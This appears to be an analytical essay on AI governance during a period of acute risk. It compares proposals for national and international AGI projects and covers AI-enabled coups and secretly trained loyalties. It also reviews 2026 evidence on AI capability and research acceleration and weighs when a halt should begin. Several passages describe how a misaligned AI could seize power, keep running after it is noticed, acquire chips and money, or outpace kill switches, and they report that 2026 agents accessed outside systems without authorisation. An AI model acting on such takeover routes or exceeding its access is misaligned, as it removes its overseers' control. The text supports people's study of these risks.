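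Promising to share the benefits would remove only part of the motive for an attack. Suppose an excluded state assigns a value of 2 to its rival winning and 5 to sabotaging the rival's project. It will attack if it can. An offer of benefits worth 6 would change its mind, provided it believed the offer and expected the system to be safe. But if it thought the system had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the offer would be worth only 4.8, and it would still prefer to attack. The project would therefore have to convince its rivals that the system was aligned, which is hard while keeping the research secret.

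### Seizing power with AI

An aligned system can be dangerous because of whom it obeys. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves. Those in charge of an AI project could train secret loyalties into systems that the army or the government later uses. Or a few insiders could keep the best capabilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design for themselves.

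Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against such uses, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several independent parties access to the most capable systems. Sharing access conflicts with MIRI's preference for secrecy, and each additional party is another place the system could leak from.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who accept a dictatorship to avoid extinction might get both. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it to do so, and they can't easily have other people control it at the same time. A misaligned system could then very easily take power for itself. Checks on a project's leaders therefore also help guard against its AI taking power.

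### One government or several

A single American project would end the race between American companies and could protect its models better than those companies do. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether creating one would be wise. Under these proposals, Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to refuse new training runs or wider permissions for AI systems. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and anyone could object to a decision anonymously through a representative.

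These rules would restrain the project's managers. They would be weaker against a president who decided to ignore the board, and they would do little to reassure China.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes sharing control of the project among nine founding countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training frontier AI models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

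The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the system and whether to deploy it, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. The US could therefore block such a decision but not impose one. Half the data centres would be in other member countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock a model without the consent of six governments.

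This arrangement would make it considerably harder for one leader to take control, but it has gaps. Encryption protects a stored model better than a running one, because chips have to decrypt a model to run it. A kill switch is useful only if its holders notice a seizure of power before someone disables the switch. The US would decide everything that did not count as major, so its power would depend heavily on how "major" was defined.

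The proposal deals less well with attacks by rivals. Countries that agreed to stop frontier training would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of a 10% stake reserved for them, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These terms might satisfy many of them. China could join, but not as a founder, and it might well see the project as an American one with partners.

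Forethought considers the project tentatively desirable but admits that it could be slow, bureaucratic and harder to secure. The project would also bring AGI sooner by funding training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts this in return for a lead that would let the project stop and start, but the trade-off is a bad one if the members then fail to agree on stopping.

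The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation founded to own the global satellite communications system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. The precedent supports shared ownership, but no member could have used a communications satellite to overpower the others.

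The project's members would also have to enforce their ban on outside training, which requires much of the same chip tracking and inspection as a halt. If they could enforce the ban worldwide, they would no longer need to rush to build a superhuman system and could take the years that MIRI's conditions require.

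## How the answer changes with AI capability

How hard it is to enforce a ban on dangerous AI, and how much AI can help, depend on what AI systems can already do. This section compares the systems of late 2026, expert-level AI and superhuman systems. Only the first exist, so claims about the other two are forecasts.

### What the systems of late 2026 can do

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR considered its earlier tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, so it added much longer ones in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth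 of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours might really be 17 hours or 92 hours.

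Horizons are much shorter in everyday work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By METR's 50% standard, that is a horizon of about three hours at most. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard of 80% success and gets horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark trends imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled people, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even so, reading "a working week" as a week of an expert's job greatly overestimates what these systems can do.

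The AI systems of late 2026 do worst where a task has no checkable answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These systems are therefore not yet expert-level AI, though they beat most experts at some things.

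### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and the company had not yet found a sustained doubling of its pace. Two months later, after 11 weeks at the company, METR concluded that the pace had probably doubled.

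METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. By that estimate, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice its old pace.

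Other measures give very different results. Staff who use Anthropic's best internal model think it makes them about 12 times as productive. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's own estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

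OpenAI's models show no doubling in their rate of improvement. On OpenAI's own version of the index, they have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 Epoch AI finds for the whole frontier, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"). Epoch AI had earlier found that acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and might not extend to other work. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of Anthropic's acceleration by higher spending and other inputs.

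Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It is plausible that one company has doubled its pace on well-specified tasks, but there is little public evidence that AI research as a whole has done so.

Even a real doubling would not show that the process can sustain itself. Suppose the next step in AI progress takes a year, each later step needs *q* times as much research as the one before, and each completed step makes research *s* times as fast. Then the step after *n* others takes

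(q / s)ⁿ years.

If *q* is 1.5 and *s* is 1.3, each step takes 15% longer than the last, so progress slows. If *s* is 2, the steps take 12 months, nine months, just under seven and so on, and an endless series would fit into four years. In practice, progress would hit some limit first, but it could still be substantial within those four years.

Nobody has measured *q* or *s*. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it is not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The loop also still depends on human researchers and would largely stop without them. METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people, and OpenAI's specialists credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

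### Whether current systems are still passively safe

In 2026, agents from several laboratories accessed outside systems without authorisation. GPT-6 Astra also became the first model that OpenAI rated at its Critical level for cyber capabilities. No one can now assume that a misaligned system is harmless just because its judgement is worse than a human expert's.

The threshold *D*, however, concerns existential catastrophe. To cause one, a system that has broken into someone's computers would still have to keep running after people noticed, obtain its own chips and money, and defeat or outlast governments trying to stop it. None of the 2026 incidents came close to that, and the developers could still suspend training afterwards.

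Christiano is less reassured. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that the most serious incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. It mainly lacked agents that saw people as obstacles and wanted full control. The missing elements are partly matters of motive, and a change in training could alter a system's motives without making it more capable.

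A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence about *D*, and what the systems cannot do is better evidence. Even if none of 20 independent incidents of this kind had escalated, the chance of escalation per incident could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, whereas in May METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. But METR also thinks it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and Anthropic has since finished training two more internal models.

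The systems of late 2026 are therefore probably still below *D* when they act alone, although the margin is shrinking and nobody knows how large it is. The margin is smaller for a stolen system, because the thief can supply the long-term plan and judgement it lacks and remove its developer's safeguards.

### How long a leader could act alone

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, but that is the lag between public releases. One of Anthropic's internal models finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November. If open models take four months after a release to catch up, they will match that model at least seven months after Anthropic finished training it.

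Rival companies are much closer, and they have unreleased models too. The top place on Epoch AI's index typically changes hands after about seven weeks. A leader should therefore plan on having weeks to finish something before anyone else has a comparable system, or four to eight months if it worries only about publicly downloadable systems.

If AI speeds up research, the lag could quickly grow or shrink, depending on whether open developers speed up along with the leader. At 14 points a year, the current four-month lag equals 4.7 points on the index. If the leader doubled its pace for a year while open developers continued as before, the gap would grow to 18.7 points and the lag would quadruple to 16 months. If open developers doubled their pace as well, the gap would stay at 4.7 points, but they would cover that distance in two months, half the current lag.

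There are several reasons why a lag in test scores may be a poor guide to a lag in danger:

- Followers can train for the tests, which makes them look closer than they are.
- Hacking is easy to practise and score automatically, so followers may catch up in it sooner than in strategy or research judgement. A short lag in cyber skills need not mean a short lag in the ability to take over.
- A follower with an equally good model may have far fewer chips to run it on. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies use their own models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does.
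- Theft reduces the lag to zero.

A lead also has to be long enough for what people want to do with it. In early December 2026, American agencies and large technology companies urged everyone to move quickly to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, following recent advances in cryptography. thezvi warns in *AI #197* that AI will produce abilities nobody planned for, and that some would have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. A four-month lead is useful for repairing a single program but far too short for replacing encryption in the world's banks, hospitals and power stations.

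### The three levels compared

The table assumes that nobody has yet imposed a halt. "Within a year" means within a year of the first such system.

| | Late-2026 systems | Expert-level AI | Superhuman systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can add | Repairs to software and to known faults in models; help with inspections | Most of the labour in alignment research, defence and verification | New technology or strategy that might end the period directly |
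| Harm if misaligned or stolen | Serious cyberattacks and other crimes; existential catastrophe unlikely | Engineered disease, coups, sabotaged research, or a secret project to build something stronger | Extinction or permanent loss of human control |
| Who could have one within a year | Anyone with enough chips to run an open model | Several American companies, then Chinese ones, then anyone, unless governments restrict release | Perhaps one project if progress is fast, several if it is slow, and any successful thief |
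| What people must still agree on or enforce | Everything: limits on development, chip tracking and responses to violations | Secure models, limits on automated AI research, and a stop before superhuman AI | A ban before anyone builds one, or prior agreement on who controls it and for what purpose |

The AI systems of late 2026 cannot end the acute risk period, so governments would have to make the political decision to end it and enforce that decision. A halt is also easiest to enforce at this stage, because frontier development still requires enormous computing clusters and hundreds of skilled people.

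Expert-level AI can do far more of the work, but a stolen copy would be just as capable. MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 chips undeclared. If each chip can run ten copies of an expert-level system, together they can do the work of 160 experts around the clock, or about 670 people working 40 hours a week. A limit designed to prevent training would therefore let someone run the equivalent of a substantial research department without declaring it. Governments would have to keep such models from escaping, or lower the limit so far that many ordinary businesses came under inspection.

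Expert-level AI might therefore be above *U* for governments that have already agreed to stop, but below it for one company whose rivals continue.

Ending the acute risk period with a superhuman system requires the least cooperation, but it also leaves the least room to correct mistakes. Inspectors, courts and kill switches still help against people who want to misuse an aligned system, but they are of little use against a misaligned system that can outwit their operators. Any agreement therefore has to be in place before the system is built. Governments can write rules for expert-level AI after seeing it cause trouble, but they may not get that opportunity with superhuman AI.

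### The timing problem

An agreement is easiest to enforce while few people can build a dangerous system. The evidence most likely to persuade governments, such as AI visibly doing the work of leading scientists or causing a major disaster, may not arrive until many people can build such a system.

Suppose governments have a 5% chance of agreeing to a halt this year, 20% next year and 50% in two years, because the evidence gets stronger. Meanwhile, the chance that such a halt would hold falls from 80% to 50% and then to 10%. The overall chance of a lasting halt is then 4% this year, 10% next year and 5% in two years. In this example, the best time for a halt is next year, before most governments are convinced, and waiting another year halves the chance of a lasting one. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the risk of a catastrophe while everyone waits.

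Preparation can change the result, and registering chips and securing models doesn't require governments to believe that catastrophe is near. If doing this now gave a halt in two years a 40% chance of holding instead of 10%, the overall chance for that year would rise from 5% to 20%.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano similarly argues that companies should pause algorithmic progress now, until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence midway through its development, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

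Pausing early also has a political disadvantage. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil, includes the remark that if developers pause now, "people still won't understand what's at stake". A pause stops new and alarming capabilities from appearing, so support for it may fade before anyone has negotiated a treaty. The case for pausing early is therefore much stronger if governments use the time to set up enforcement than if they just wait.

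Better measurements could provide the evidence sooner, but the most convincing data may also help others develop AI faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying they kept a roadmap from competitors. That is a reason to withhold the data from rivals, but hardly from governments. thezvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

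OpenAI has published its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and proposed it as a shared measure for pacing development. Perplexity would be a risky basis for a treaty. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they were released almost three years apart. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture, so a limit based on perplexity would have allowed it.

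### Slow and fast progress

How long AI stays at each capability level also affects which ways of ending the acute risk period are available. If the leader goes from expert-level to superhuman AI in less time than others need to catch up, it will have a superhuman system before they have even expert-level AI. If it takes longer, many groups will have expert-level AI before anyone has a superhuman system.

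Open developers have an *L* of four months, so if *G* is five years, anyone who can download a model has expert-level AI for more than four and a half years before the first superhuman system. This weakens biological security and makes a halt increasingly hard to enforce. But the long gap also gives people time to install defences, learn from failures and negotiate in stages. If AI makes safety research 3.6 times as fast, as in the earlier example with human checking, five years yield 18 years' worth of research.

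If *G* is three months, the same speed-up yields less than a year's worth of progress. Vaccine factories, treaties and secure software cannot spread across the world in that time. The only realistic ways to end the acute risk period are a halt that begins before expert-level AI, or a pivotal act by whoever reaches superhuman AI first. The leader would have only weeks to decide whether to act, and would probably have to align the system in the same period. Fast progress therefore makes a pivotal act look more necessary, but also makes it more dangerous.

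If *G* is between these extremes, at one or two years, a short pause at expert level might do a lot of good, provided every leading developer took part. Enhanced researchers would arrive too late in all of these cases unless a halt had already begun.

Forecasters disagree about how soon the next advances in AI will come. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, members of the AI Futures Project predicted after METR's report that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

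Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most urgent of these warnings as outliers within a small community whose premises many people dispute. The results on judgement and everyday work support caution about the warnings. They are less reassuring about *G*, because a long wait for expert-level AI does not imply a long wait afterwards. If the missing skill is research judgement, AI might acquire it late and then improve itself very quickly.

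Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that civilisation needs a workable plan even on the slower forecast, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. thezvi adds that a plan fails if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it has no fallback for a slower transition. A crash programme to build vaccines and train inspectors achieves little if the transition takes three months. If it takes five years, rivals will catch up long before the end, so a leader gains little from a secret project to finish first.
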